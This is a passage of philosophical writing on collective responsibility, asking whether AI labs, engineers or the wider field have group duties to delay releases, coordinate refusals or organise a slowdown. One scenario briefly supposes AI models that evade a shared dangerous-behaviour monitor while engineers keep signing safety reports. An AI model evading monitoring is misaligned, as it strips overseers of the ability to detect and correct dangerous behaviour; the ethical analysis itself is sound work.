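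Even a small team may be organised for some purposes and not for others. Politi's *Who ought to look towards the horizon?* gives the example of a University of Oslo project to match blood cancer patients with treatments, partly with an AI tool. He followed the project from September 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 13 of its members. Nine spoke of making decisions as a "we", mostly about research methods. For example, a researcher would interpret her results with the lead scientist before publishing them.

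They did not decide together about the project's effects on society. Seven said they wanted their work to benefit people, but when Politi asked about its wider effects, most could offer only hopes. Some told him they were not qualified to think about such things and left them to the senior scientists, though nobody had decided that the senior staff should do this thinking for the group. One of the lead scientists wanted everyone to look further ahead, but admitted that his team was "a bit more on the here-and-now".

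Politi concludes that the team was at best a "semi-collective" moral agent. His study shows that a team can be good at deciding technical questions together without ever asking moral ones. We can't tell how common this is, because he studied only one team, which he had joined himself, and the lead scientists suggested the volunteers he interviewed. The team may still have been able to have duties. On Collins's account, a group only has to be capable of attending to moral considerations, and a team that can choose a statistical model by discussion could presumably discuss the effects of its work in the same way.

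### If a company cannot feel

Many people find it odd to say that a company has moral duties, because a company cannot feel guilt or care about anyone. *Collectives and moral agency* (Haksar, 1998) argues that a body such as the International Monetary Fund could not deserve to suffer as a collective, because only its members can suffer. If being responsible means deserving to suffer for what one has done, then labs cannot be responsible.

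List accepts that groups are not conscious, because companies lack the kind of information processing that seems to go with consciousness in brains. He thinks a company can still be responsible for what it does if it can judge its options morally and act on that judgement, and we can penalise it with fines or restrictions on its business. But because it is not conscious, it has no interests that count for their own sake, so any rights it has must be justified by their benefits to people, and perhaps animals. A regulator that closed a lab might wrong its employees or customers, but it would not wrong the lab in the way that imprisoning an innocent person wrongs that person.

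Another reply is that most of the duties a lab could have are duties to act. *The Tripartite Model* concerns duties to do things or bring things about, and sets aside duties to have emotions. A lab can delay a release without feeling concern for anyone. Haksar's point is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a lab deserves punishment than to the claim that it has a duty. Feeling could still matter in practice, since an organisation with no conscience may be more likely to ignore its duties. But a lab's employees have feelings, and its procedures can give their concerns more or less influence over what it does.

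A more practical objection is that treating companies as moral agents leads to worse results. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* blames this mistake for the weakness of corporate social responsibility, and suggests that corporate social responsibility would do better as a political goal. The objection would be serious if appeals to a lab's conscience replaced regulation, but we can hold that a lab has duties and also want laws that enforce them.

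List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List suggests that powerful organisations in high-stakes fields should have to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they are licensed to operate. An AI lab might then have to prove that a moral objection from its staff could change a decision.

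### Pressure from investors and the market

A lab with excellent procedures may still say that it has no choice. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that advanced models require enormous investment, and that investors will stop funding them unless they expect a profit. They think it plausible that labs must keep launching products to show that further investment will be profitable. A lab has no duty to delay a release if it really cannot delay it.

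Politi says that a responsible agent must be able to act free from external pressures. Taken literally, this condition would excuse almost everyone, since few people or companies act under no pressure. List asks instead whether the agent had a real alternative, and whether its own judgement made the difference to what it did. If a board considers a safer course and rejects it, the company could have acted otherwise.

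By this test, a lab that would lose money or customers by delaying is still able to delay. The loss may be a reason not to, and if it is large enough it may outweigh the duty. Even a lab that would go bankrupt could withhold a dangerous model, although this might be too much to ask unless the danger were very great. But it could not also pay for ten more years of safety research.

Whether pressure excuses a failure to delay a release also depends on who applies it. If shareholders will replace any chief executive who delays, she may be unable to bring about a delay and so have an excuse. The lab does not have the same excuse, because its owners take part in its decisions, and List includes directors and shareholders among those who may be responsible for authorising a company's actions. Competition comes from outside the lab. It can make a delay costly and mean that other labs will go ahead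 anyway, but it does not usually stop a lab from holding back its own model.

A lab sometimes causes its own inability to act. Lawford-Smith's student locked in the bathroom would have no excuse for missing the protest if she had locked the door herself and thrown the key out of the window. A lab that signs contracts promising a release by a fixed date, whatever its test results, can't later use those contracts as an excuse. If it may one day have a duty to delay a release, then before taking investors' money it should make sure they will allow a delay.

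## Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Engineers at rival labs have no accepted way of making decisions together. If a duty can belong only to something that can decide and act, these engineers have no duty as a group, even if they all agree. Virginia Held's 1970 paper, "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?", is the classic argument against this kind of conclusion. By a random collection, Held means a set of people with no decision procedure, such as passengers who happen to share a subway car.

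### Held's two cases

In the first case, one passenger in a subway car beats another to death while the other passengers, who are strangers to one another, look on. Two or more of them could very probably have subdued the attacker without serious injury to themselves. It was obvious what they should do, and Held concludes that we would hold the random collection responsible for failing to act as a group.

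In the second case, several strangers find an injured man trapped in a collapsed building. They could get him out by working together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. In Held's view, they are not responsible for failing to take the right course, because it was not obvious, but they may be responsible for failing to form a group that could have chosen a course.

Held's second conclusion is that all the individuals may be responsible for not trying to turn the collection into an organised group, although none of them is responsible for omitting what an organised group ought to have done. Philosophers who think that unorganised groups cannot have duties can accept this, because one person can have a duty to help organise others. The subway case is harder for them to accept, because Held says the passengers are responsible for not stopping the attack.

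She discusses backward-looking responsibility, so concluding that the passengers had a duty takes a further step. She doesn't even rely on the claim that they deserve blame. Petersson (2007) points out in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* that she mentions deserving blame as a possible condition of responsibility and then sets it aside.

Petersson also reports Stanley Bates's 1971 objection that the groups in Held's examples all have at least an informal decision procedure, because their members discuss what they might do together. If so, her examples don't show that a group with no procedure at all can be responsible. But if the passengers sat in silence, most of us would judge them no less harshly.

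Held says that if a random collection is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible too, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, tests this with a version of the subway case in which the attacker is too strong for any one passenger to stop. You call the police and ask the other passengers who will help, but they avoid your eyes. By the time the police arrive at the next station, the victim has suffered injuries that two people acting together could have prevented. The group failed to act and you belonged to it, yet you don't deserve even a small share of the blame. So if the group is responsible, not every member is, contrary to what Held says.

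### The case against group duties

Suppose someone on the platform shouts through the window, "You people must stop him!" Each passenger hears this, thinks about it, and either gets up or stays in her seat. Critics of group duties say that there is nobody besides the individual passengers to hear the demand, think it over or comply with it.

Collins relies mainly on the middle step, since an unorganised group makes no decisions that a duty could guide. She claims this at least for large groups, so a small one, such as the passengers in a subway car, might still have a duty. The philosopher Niels de Haan argues that a group can have duties only if it has moral competence, roughly the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. He thinks a group with a shared purpose but no decision procedure lacks this competence, even if we count it as an agent. On his view, the AI safety community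 would not acquire duties as a group just because its members all want to prevent a catastrophe.

Lawford-Smith focuses on whether the group can comply. She imagines a cattle farm that will close if fewer than 60 per cent of its regular customers place orders this month. By chance, enough customers fall ill, travel or receive food as a gift that the farm closes. The customers have, in a sense, driven it out of business, so it must have been possible for them to do so. But this was a fluke, and a duty requires more than the bare possibility of complying.

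Lawford-Smith thinks each passenger still has duties. In her view, the most plausible examples of group duties are really examples of individuals' duties to be responsive to one another. Each passenger should watch the others, show that she is willing to help, and move when somebody else moves. Organising is also easier than it sounds. Somebody has to set common goals and a way of assigning roles, at least two people have to take these into account in their own decisions, and somebody has to assign the roles. If a passenger says "You two take his arms and I'll pull the emergency cord" and the others go along with it, that may be enough to make them an organised group, which can have a duty.

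If the passengers' duties before anyone speaks were all conditional, like those of the ten people at the beam, they could all sit still without breaching a duty, so Lawford-Smith's account requires somebody to have a duty to make the first move. If each of them has a duty to speak up or catch a neighbour's eye without waiting for the others, the silent passengers have all breached a duty, and we can criticise them without saying that the group had one.

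### Four replies

Wringe deals with the problem that an unorganised group can't hear a demand by distinguishing who has a duty from who it is addressed to. The passengers together have the duty to stop the attack, but the shout is addressed to each of them, and each can hear it. Similarly, a company has the duty to file its accounts, but the reminder goes to an accountant. The comparison is imperfect because the accountant has authority to act for the company, while no passenger has authority to act for the rest. But in Wringe's view a passenger doesn't need that authority, because she only has to do her part.

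Wringe adds a group duty mainly because it explains the individual ones. *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) quotes his argument that one underlying duty gives a more unified picture than many unconnected duties to cooperate. A critic can answer that the danger to the victim already connects those duties. Even without a group duty, that danger explains why each passenger should call for help, look for a partner and stand up.

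Schwenkenbecher starts from a real rescue in 2011, when passers-by found a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car. A few tried to lift the car and failed, but eight people eventually lifted it together and saved his life. She thinks the eight had a joint duty, like the five strangers at the car crash. To make this fit "ought implies can", she gives the principle an individual and a joint version. An agent who ought to do something must be able to do it, and agents who jointly ought to do something must jointly be able to do it.

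The individuals do the deliberating, each asking what "we" can do as well as what "I" can do. Schwenkenbecher borrows a demanding account of acting together from Philip Pettit and David Schweikard. Each person must intend that they perform the action together, and must intend to do her own part because she believes that the others intend to do theirs. They must also all believe that these conditions hold. Eight people around a burning car can meet these conditions in seconds.

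On this account, each person must first find out whether there is a joint duty. If there is, they must help fulfil it. If there isn't, they must either help create the conditions for one or do whatever else they can to help, depending on which looks more likely to succeed. Schwenkenbecher concludes that strangers rarely acquire joint duties, so she disagrees with the critics about fewer cases than one might expect.

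Gunnar Björnsson also defends shared duties without a group agent, but he derives them from a general account of duty. Roughly, I have a duty to do something if I would do it, in the normal way, provided I cared as I should about what matters morally. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school has breached a duty because a father who cared as he should would have remembered. Likewise, several people share a duty to bring something about if it would happen, in the normal way, provided each of them cared as they should. If all the passengers cared enough, somebody would call out, others would join in, and the attack would stop. On this account only individuals have to care or think, so the group does not need a mind of its own.

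Felix Pinkert takes up the problem of compliance by asking what it takes for the members of a loose group to be able to do something together. They need some way of finding a combination of actions that would succeed, not just for one to exist. Suppose a safe will open if three strangers each enter the right digit, but none of them knows any of the digits. Nobody would say that the three can open the safe, even though some combination of their actions would open it. If they could phone the owner, it would be more reasonable to say that they can open it, though not yet.

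The safe also shows what is wrong with testing a group's ability by asking whether its members would succeed if they all tried. Three strangers could all try hard to open it and still fail. Engineers who all wanted to make AI safer might similarly work against one another, for instance if some quit in protest while others stayed to influence their labs.

### Who belongs to the group

A group with no membership list has uncertain boundaries. Petersson imagines an injured person who dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. In purely causal terms, the death depended as much on two people on the other side of the world as on two bystanders, because either pair would have saved the victim by lifting the girder. Most of us would blame only people who could have helped and knowingly chose not to.

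The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is willing to draw the boundary wherever sanctions would work best. He compares this to strict liability, which makes people legally responsible for damage they caused even if they were not at fault. Petersson replies that strict liability mainly serves to compensate people and prevent harm. It may justify sanctions against a group, but it gives no reason to think the group did wrong.

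On his own test, a person belongs to a group that acts, or fails to act, only if she sees herself as part of a unit that can bring something about, and this helps explain her behaviour. The test excludes people who never heard of the victim. It may also exclude someone who should be included, such as a passenger who watches the whole attack and never considers that she and the others could stop it. Her failure to consider this seems to be part of what she did wrong.

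Schmid agrees that people have to see an action or failure as their own. He adapts a story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus, saw a shabbily dressed man and did not realise he was looking into a mirror. In Schmid's version, Mach sees the man rudely blocking an elderly person's way. Mach knows that somebody is doing wrong, but not that he is the one doing it. An engineer who complains that "AI engineers" ignore a danger could be making the same mistake.

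When one person sees the problem and another does not, Schmid thinks the first should start by pointing it out. If the second then refuses to help, they have failed together, but only the one who refused is to blame. This is why the passenger who asked for help can truthfully say "we failed" without having anything to feel guilty about.

### Does blame prove that there was a duty?

A common argument that unorganised groups have duties is that we blame them for failing to act, and a group deserves blame for not doing something only if it had a duty to do it.

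People get angry with groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Tollefsen argues that we can't explain this anger as misdirected or as really aimed at the members. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, observes that some of it is directed at groups that lack one or more of the capacities of a fully formed group agent. But the practice could be mistaken, as the encyclopedia also notes. H. D. Lewis, writing in 1948, called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought that only individuals could be guilty, and only for conduct that they themselves considered wrong. Even if that goes too far, our anger at the passengers may just be anger at each person who sat still. If we learn that one of them tried to get help, we tend to stop being angry with her.

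Showing that a group is to blame for a wrong may not show that it had a duty as a group. *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues against Type-Symmetry, the principle that each type of responsibility requires the breach of the same type of duty. If the principle were true, a group could be responsible as a group only if it had breached a duty that it had as a group. The paper argues that breaches of individual duties can also lead to a wrong for which only the group is responsible.

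Suppose that three labs each promise to keep a piece of software private, and all three break their promises. The software is harmless unless all three pieces are combined, but criminals combine them into a tool that shuts down a hospital's computers. Each lab has breached its own duty. The shutdown can't be divided into three smaller shutdowns, one for each lab, so it makes sense to hold the labs responsible for it together. We can do this without supposing that they also had a duty as a group.

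The passengers fit this pattern too. Schwenkenbecher objects that if they had only individual duties, we could accuse them of not doing their part but not of failing to save the victim, which seems too lenient. If Type-Symmetry is false, her opponents can reply that each passenger breached a duty to help, and that together the passengers are responsible for the death that followed. The argument from blame therefore doesn't prove that there are group duties, though that is no reason to deny them.

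A case in which everyone fulfilled their individual duties and the group still deserved blame would help her side more. Schmid discusses a possible example from Sara Rachel Chant. Three people are pointing guns at one another, and anyone who lowers a gun risks a shooting. Nearby, a child is dying of thirst. Each of the three has a last sip of water, and saving the child would take all three sips. Chant thinks that none of them is individually responsible for failing to help, but that they are responsible as a collection. Schmid asks what makes the child's death their failure, and suggests it is that they chose to threaten one another. If so, the example looks less like blame without individual wrongdoing, because each of them presumably had some choice about entering the standoff.

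### The problem of many hands

The standoff is close to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which a group seems responsible for a result although no member meets the conditions for responsibility. Held's subway case is different because each passenger knew what was happening and could at least have spoken up.

In one plausible case, an engineer at an AI lab publishes a training method that makes models more persistent when a task goes wrong. An engineer at another lab uses it in a customer service product, where persistence is useful. A third engineer, at a bank, tests the product in the ordinary way and connects it to the payment system. One night the product meets an error, keeps retrying a refund and empties an account. Each engineer may have acted reasonably given what she knew, yet it would be odd to treat the loss as bad luck, like storm damage.

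Holding the three engineers responsible as a group gives us someone to blame, but it does not tell us who must repair the damage. Collins (2017), in *Filling collective duty gaps*, describes the corresponding problem about duties, in which a group has caused harm that somebody should remedy, but too few of its members, or none, did anything that would justify making them remedy it. Her examples range from plane crashes to climate change. She argues that two promising ways of filling such gaps fail. She thinks we can answer the objections that gap-filling duties are unfair or too demanding, but that these duties still need a positive justification. We would need to give the first engineer, for example, a reason to repay the customer beyond the fact that somebody has to and she is available.

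*Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) proposes that, when it is hard to establish whether a disorganised group is responsible for something, we should ask whether the group is responsible or irresponsible in the way a person can be. A field whose engineers routinely published methods without saying how those methods fail might be irresponsible even if nobody could trace an accident to the field. This seems a fair criticism, but it gives the engineers less help in deciding who should do what about the problem.

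The problem also shrinks after the first accident. Before it, the engineer who published the method may have had no reason to think about payment systems. Afterwards, she knows that other people combine methods like hers in ways that nobody checks, and she can warn them. If she says nothing and a similar accident follows, she can no longer say that she couldn't have known, so the second accident would be more like the subway case.

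### Engineers at five labs

Suppose engineers at five labs use the same tool to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, and they have all learned that models can evade it. Each lab releases a model only after an engineer signs a safety report that relies on the tool. If one engineer refuses to sign, her manager will ask another, but if most refused, the labs would have to repair the tool. The engineers know one another from conferences and could discuss the fault without revealing anything confidential, but they have no organisation.

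What they should do is fairly obvious, as in the subway. The accounts disagree about who has a duty to stop the unsound reports:

| Account | Who has the duty? | What should one engineer do first? |
|---|---|---|
| Wringe | The engineers as a group | Start on her part, which includes finding out who else will refuse |
| Schwenkenbecher | The engineers jointly, if they can act together | Find out whether they can |
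| Björnsson | The engineers share it, if caring as they should would lead them to refuse | What an engineer who cared enough would do, such as contact the others |
| Pinkert | The engineers together, if they have a way to coordinate | Use it |
| Lawford-Smith | Nobody, until the engineers are organised | Show that she is willing, and respond to the others or help them organise |

The middle column varies much more than the last one. An engineer who had read all five philosophers would still begin by messaging her counterparts at the other labs. If they agreed to refuse, she should refuse too. If they made clear that they would keep signing, none of these accounts would require her to keep trying to organise a refusal that could not succeed. She might still have other duties, such as telling the truth in her own report. To this extent, the dispute is about how to describe duties that both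 sides recognise.

The choice between the two views matters more in practice if the engineers do nothing. Suppose they all keep signing, a lab releases a model that the tool should have caught, and the model harms people. If the engineers had a duty together to stop the reports, they have breached it, and the victims can reasonably expect them to put things right together. If they had only individual duties, each engineer has to answer for her own silence, and holding them to a shared repair would need another justification, perhaps that they are jointly responsible for the harm. The two views may also treat an engineer who tried to organise a refusal differently. She is blameless on both, but on the group view she belongs to a group that breached its duty, so she may have some reason to join in the repair.

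The accounts can also disagree about who was in the group. An engineer at a sixth lab who has never heard of the fault is clearly outside it. The case is less clear for an engineer who knows about the fault but has always thought of it as somebody else's problem. Petersson's test may leave her out, since she never saw herself as part of a group that could act. Björnsson's would probably include her, because if she had cared as she should, she would have asked whether she could help.

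Insisting on an organisation first may waste time. If the engineers can all refuse on the same day after one conversation, they don't need a constitution or a committee. Schwenkenbecher makes this point about joint action in general, but accepts that some tasks require an organised group. Lawford-Smith's account of a duty to be responsive can support the same advice.

Slowing development across the whole field is more like the collapsed building. Engineers who want a slowdown may disagree about which models it should cover, how long it should last and how anyone would check. There are also too many of them for each to form a reliable belief about what the others intend. In the journal version of his paper, *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (2008), Petersson notes that Held and others draw their conclusions from thought experiments about small groups but also apply them to large-scale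 failures. Extending the conclusions in this way is open to the same doubt as generalising from the two neighbours at the burning building.

The two sides nearly agree about the field as a whole. Schwenkenbecher's conditions for a joint duty probably fail for it, and Collins's argument applies most clearly to groups of that size. Wringe might still say that engineers everywhere have a collective duty to slow down, since he thinks even humanity has duties towards people in poverty.

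Even if he is right, an engineer cannot simply do her part if a slowdown is like lifting the beam, because the task has no parts until somebody divides it up. She would still need some way of settling with the others what each of them should do, which Held thought the strangers at the collapsed building should have tried to create. The view that each engineer must simply do her part is similar to one about citizens and just institutions that de Haan and Schwenkenbecher (2024), in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, call the "Simple View".

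## When scattered people must form a body that can decide

If an engineer and the others who want a slowdown have no way of dividing up the task, perhaps they have a duty to create one. Collins argued for such a duty in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) and loosened it in her 2019 book. The engineer would have to found an association under the earlier version, but might only have to talk to her colleagues under the later one.

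### The argument of 2013

Collins begins with a case where only an organised group could do something morally important, but no such group exists. Her argument has three steps.

1. By the agency principle and "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do the thing itself as long as nobody has organised the group.
2. But an individual can take steps towards forming the group, and in some circumstances she has a duty to take them. This is her collectivisation duty.
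3. Once the group exists it is able to act, and it then acquires the duty that nobody had before.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because the fact that nobody has a duty to slow the field is no reason to set up a body that could slow it. The reason has to be that a slowdown would be worth having, and in *The Tripartite Model* Collins grounds the later version of the duty in the value of outcomes. Someone who doubts that a slowdown would help can therefore accept the general argument and still deny that researchers must organise for one.

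Elizabeth Kahn, a political theorist who builds on Collins's work, explains in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* (2018) that the duty holds only when a moral task is urgent and no existing agent can perform it. Her later paper *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023) adds that the people concerned must be able to help by organising. If one company controls a faulty program, its users have no collectivisation duty to repair it, because the company can. The duty is more plausible if the same fault runs through the programs of fifty companies and no body covers them all.

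What the engineer must do changes as the group takes shape. At first she must take steps that could lead to a group able to deal with the problem reliably, such as proposing a meeting or answering someone else's proposal. She does not have to succeed, since the others may refuse. Once the group exists, it must adopt a plan that can deal with the problem, and she must carry out her role in it. Suppose researchers form an association to check whether labs are keeping to an agreed pause. If it asks her to spend two years inspecting computing records, she must do far more than when she only had to email others to propose a meeting.

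### What changed in 2019

Gendreau quotes the main principle of the 2019 book. When no other group is better able to do what morality requires, members of an unorganised group have a duty to be responsive to one another "with a view to the outcome being produced or to the collective being formed". In the 2013 passage that Kahn quotes, the only aim was "there being a collective that can reliably address the circumstance". The 2019 principle also lets members aim at the outcome itself. Collins calls the new duty a coordination duty.

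In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, her reply to four commentators, Collins discusses an example in which forming a body would add nothing. Three people are out riding when one of them, Jane, falls off her horse, and a cyclist and some paramedics become involved. They have no procedure for making group decisions, but they all want to help Jane and they all know it. Each can do her part on the assumption that the others will do theirs, so one rider tends to Jane while the other minds the horses. Collins concludes that forming a collective is often unnecessary.

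In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson reports that Collins defines being "responsive" to someone as acting to get her to respond to reasons or duties you think she has. An engineer is responsive if she tells her counterpart at a rival lab that their monitoring tool is faulty, expecting this to affect what he signs. If she refuses to sign and tells nobody, she may be doing the right thing, but she is not coordinating.

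The duty also holds only if the outcome is important and the group can produce it. Collins counts an unorganised group as able if each member can contribute and if, once enough of them act, each will do her part in a pattern that reliably secures the outcome. If a member's first step would be pointless unless others took theirs, she must at least signal that she is willing.

The riders can take one another's help for granted, but an AI researcher would be rash to do so. When a group shares some other goal, such as scientific discovery, and a moral problem comes up, Collins thinks a member should not assume that the rest will drop what they were doing. Instead, the member should do what is best given that the others will probably carry on, which may include trying to persuade them. So a researcher's coordination duty will usually begin with a conversation, not with a plan that works only if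 everyone else has already changed their mind.

### Joining forces, taking precautions and signalling

*The Duty to Join Forces* (Hindriks, 2019) describes a more active first step than signalling, for harms that no individual has enough control to prevent. An individual has no duty to prevent such a harm, but in many cases she must approach others, convince them to contribute, and then make a coordinated effort with them. Her duty does not end when a colleague responds with indifference.

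The philosophers Fleisher and Šešelja applied this duty to science in 2022, and Politi recounts their main example. Twelve children are swimming in the sea, with three parents present, when the wind starts sweeping the children out. Each parent has time to save one child by swimming, but two parents could operate a nearby boat and save all twelve. The parents must first mobilise one another, and the mobilised group then has a duty to rescue the children. They can fail at either stage. If all three dive in at once, they act bravely but save only three of the twelve children.

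Fleisher and Šešelja discuss harms to knowledge that researchers could prevent by acting together. A misleading safety test that every lab uses might be an example in AI. Each lab could patch the test for its own models, much as each parent could dive in for one child, but the shared version would stay broken. Acting together doesn't require a lasting organisation. Two parents who agree on who steers may count as organised by Collins's easy standard, even if they never meet again after the rescue.

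Kahn asks why the duty to organise should fall on some people more than others. Her first paper is about structural injustice, which arises when many people follow ordinary rules and habits that together put others in a bad position. A housing market, for example, can leave some people constantly at risk of homelessness even though no landlord or tenant has done anything unusual. People who live in such a society help to sustain the injustice, but Kahn thinks we cannot simply require them to stop. They often cannot tell which of their actions contribute, avoiding all of them would mean withdrawing from normal life, and one person's withdrawal would hardly help the victims.

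We can still ask them to take precautions, as we ask of people who put on firework displays. Kahn thinks the best precaution is to work with others to form a group that can change the structure. A person who makes a reasonable effort is not to blame if the injustice continues, but one who makes no effort may be.

In a 2023 paper, Kahn extends the argument to other harms that many uncoordinated actions produce together, including climate change and engineering faults. The aim there is to have governing agents that prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. When the harm is close and organising would take too long, there is a separate duty of restraint. Applied to AI, her argument gives an engineer who improves training methods a reason to organise that a bystander lacks, since the engineer's work may end up in a dangerous system. Kahn accepts that everyone has a general duty to promote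 justice, and she adds the contributor's duty to it. Collins's duty depends on who can help, so it could apply just as much to a safety researcher who has never made a system more dangerous.

Signalling is the least demanding of these duties. Collins (2019) argues in *Beyond individualism* that individuals must signal that they are willing to coordinate with others when they could do more good together than the sum of what each could do alone. A researcher fulfils this duty for the moment by telling her colleagues that she would join a review body if they did, even if nobody takes up the offer.

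### When something simpler will do

Scattered people must form a body only if they cannot produce the outcome without one. This follows from the 2019 principle, which lets them aim either at the outcome or at a group that could produce it. If they can produce the outcome as they are, they may choose how; otherwise, they can only aim to form the group.

Sometimes everyone can see what to do and can do it separately. Björnsson imagines a small ferry that would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways at once. They keep it upright by sitting still after a hard day's work, and they don't need a meeting to do so. Held thought a random collection of people could be responsible for inaction only if the right action was "obvious to the reasonable person" (quoted in *Collective Inaction and Epistemic Agency*) and its expected outcome was clearly favourable. People can take a safety action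 that meets this standard without first forming a body to decide on it. Refusing to sign a report one knows to be false comes close to meeting the standard.

A convention is useful when people need to follow the same pattern and it matters little who chose it. Sunbathers who arrive separately at a beach tend to put their towels a respectful distance apart. Collins uses this example in *The Tripartite Model* to show that people can share a goal and adjust to one another without a procedure for deciding as a group. Researchers could similarly come to expect every paper on a training method to describe how the method fails. A convention takes little effort to maintain and is hard for any one person to take over. But it is weak when someone gains by breaking it, as a lab may if it releases a model while its rivals wait. It also changes slowly, so it may not keep up with a new kind of model.

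Conditional promises are better suited to tasks like the beam case. If each engineer promises to stop signing reports once two hundred others have promised the same, none of them risks refusing alone. The promises also end the stalemate in which everyone would act if the others did but nobody knows this. The engineers only need someone they trust to keep count. Conditional promises work less well when their terms need interpreting. If they promise to stop training larger models until testing has caught up, someone has to decide whether it has, because the engineers may disagree.

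A government rule binds even people who would never promise anything voluntarily. Kahn thinks governments can deal with harms of this sort more reliably, efficiently and fairly than individuals can. She also expects many people to ignore moral principles that no authority imposes on them. These points favour a rule wherever a few defectors could ruin the effort, or where volunteers would otherwise bear the whole burden. But a rule may come too late, and one country's rule may not apply to labs elsewhere.

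Unlike a convention or a set of promises, a body can make a new decision when circumstances change. It can also give people different roles. *Collectives and Their Duties*, a chapter of Collins's book, argues that a collective's decisions can make its members perform coordinated roles in a way that their separate decisions would not. People therefore need a body most when they disagree about the right action, when the right action keeps changing, or when somebody has to assign roles.

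A slowdown across the field would have all these features. Researchers dispute its scope. A limit on the computing power used in training might make sense this year and be useless once someone finds a way to train with less. Some people would have to check what labs were doing while others dealt with governments, so it would not help if everyone chose the same job.

Regularly polling researchers would not make them a body that can decide. Collins imagines deciding to let a majority of four colleagues dictate what she does. This doesn't make the five of them a collective, because the other four have not committed themselves to anything. Similarly, a researcher who resolves to follow an annual survey's results has changed how she makes her own decisions, and the people who filled in the survey may not know about it.

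### A checklist for AI researchers

A person can ask five questions to judge whether she must help form a body that can decide. The table gives the answers for AI researchers who want a slowdown across the field.

| Question | Answer | Does it rest on contested facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes high enough? | Yes, if AI could cause a catastrophe and slowing down would make one less likely | Yes, on both points |
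| Have existing agents failed? | Single labs probably cannot slow the field; governments might, but may not act | Partly, because it depends on what labs and governments will do |
| Is the chance of success good enough? | Only if enough people who are hard to replace would join | Yes |
| Can the members bear the cost? | Nearly all can afford to talk to colleagues; fewer can risk their jobs | Less than the other answers, since members know their own circumstances |
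| Is there no cheaper substitute? | Probably none, apart from a government rule | Partly, because it depends on how labs would respond to promises and conventions |

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is quite likely may still expect a slowdown to backfire, so the high stakes of AI in general are not enough to answer the first question.

The second question is ambiguous because an agent can fail by being unable to act or by refusing to. Under the 2013 conditions, researchers seem to have no collectivisation duty if a government could slow the field but won't, since a capable agent exists. This would be a strange result if the government's refusal were the only reason anyone needed to organise. It seems better to count a settled refusal as a failure. Even then, researchers may do more good by organising to change the government's mind than by trying to act in its place.

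Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets two conditions on the chance of success. The prospect of bringing about the outcome must be good enough, and the individual must be able to increase its probability to an appropriate extent. Suppose, for illustration, that a body of 1,000 researchers would raise the chance of an effective slowdown from 5 to 15 per cent. Each member would add a hundredth of a percentage point on average, but the first few organisers would add much more because the rest would not join without them. Nobody knows the real figures, which depend on how easily labs could replace the members with new recruits or AI systems that do the same work.

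How much someone would have to sacrifice varies more from person to person than the other answers do. A senior researcher with savings and several job offers can publicly support a new association. A colleague whose visa depends on his employer might reasonably do no more than tell her privately that he supports it. Kahn says that the sacrifice we may ask of someone depends partly on how serious the injustice is, so a greater danger could justify asking more of both.

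The answer to the last question depends on the task. Conditional promises might start a slowdown, but they would not settle what it covers or when it ends. A convention would probably collapse as soon as one lab saw an advantage in ignoring it. A government rule could work, but researchers cannot make one themselves and would still have to decide what to ask for.

The checklist does not show that AI researchers must form a body to slow the field, because too many of the answers depend on facts that informed people dispute. But anyone who believes the stakes are high should at least find out more. A researcher could spend a few evenings asking twenty colleagues whether they would join such a body, and on what terms, and would learn something about its chance of success.

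The case is stronger for a body with a narrower job. The engineers at five labs who know that their monitoring tool is faulty can refuse to sign safety reports without forming a body. But if new faults keep appearing, somebody has to confirm each reported fault, warn the labs and judge whether the repair is good enough. This work requires repeated decisions and definite roles, and a small committee could provide both without burdening its members much. They would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, since even an optimist wants a monitoring tool that works.

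### Objections

If no individual can slow the field or form a body, then forming the body, like slowing the field, seems to be something only a group could do. *Individuals, society and the world*, a thesis on climate change, defends a collective duty to establish a global institution. Someone who accepts the agency principle cannot assign that duty to unorganised people. She would need an earlier body to hold the duty, a still earlier one to have formed that body, and so on.

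Collins avoids this regress by giving each person a duty to take steps toward forming a body, since a researcher can write to a colleague before any such body exists. The founders can also adopt a decision procedure without first having a procedure for choosing it. Friends can adopt the practice of talking until they agree just by starting to do it, and researchers can join an association because they have read its draft rules and find them acceptable.

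Björnsson doubts that everyone has a duty even to signal willingness to help. In his example, you, Kim and Jo could save a drowning swimmer together, but Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, and you have no evidence of this. He sees no reason why you should signal. Collins answers that the signal would have some value, because Kim and Jo would know that the failure was theirs alone. She adds that if signalling burdened you at all, you might have no duty to do it. This is a weak reason to signal, but the example depends on a refusal that you don't know about. A researcher who hasn't asked her colleagues usually doesn't know whether they would help either, and asking them is the obvious way to find out.

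A duty to organise could also demand too much. A new association might help with many problems, and somebody who tried to found all of them would have no time for research. Politi objects that the duty to join forces risks overburdening individual scientists and leaves it unclear how they should do it. Kahn's view partly answers the first objection, because she limits the duty to reasonable burdens and allows that concentrating on one injustice may excuse someone from making progress on others. The second is harder to answer, because a duty to "join forces" leaves open whether a researcher should draft a promise or a constitution. A sensible rule is for the researcher to propose the simplest arrangement that could work, and to suggest a body when she can name a decision that the simpler arrangement would leave open.

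Others will say that all this is the state's job, particularly since nobody elected AI researchers. Kahn agrees that governments are better placed to prevent such harms, but they do not always do so. *Modelling international collective responsibility* (2010) compares the responsibility to protect people in grave humanitarian crises with the responsibility to put out fires before there were fire departments. Neighbours presumably had to fetch water themselves until the town had a fire department. After that, they mainly had to call it and keep out of its way.

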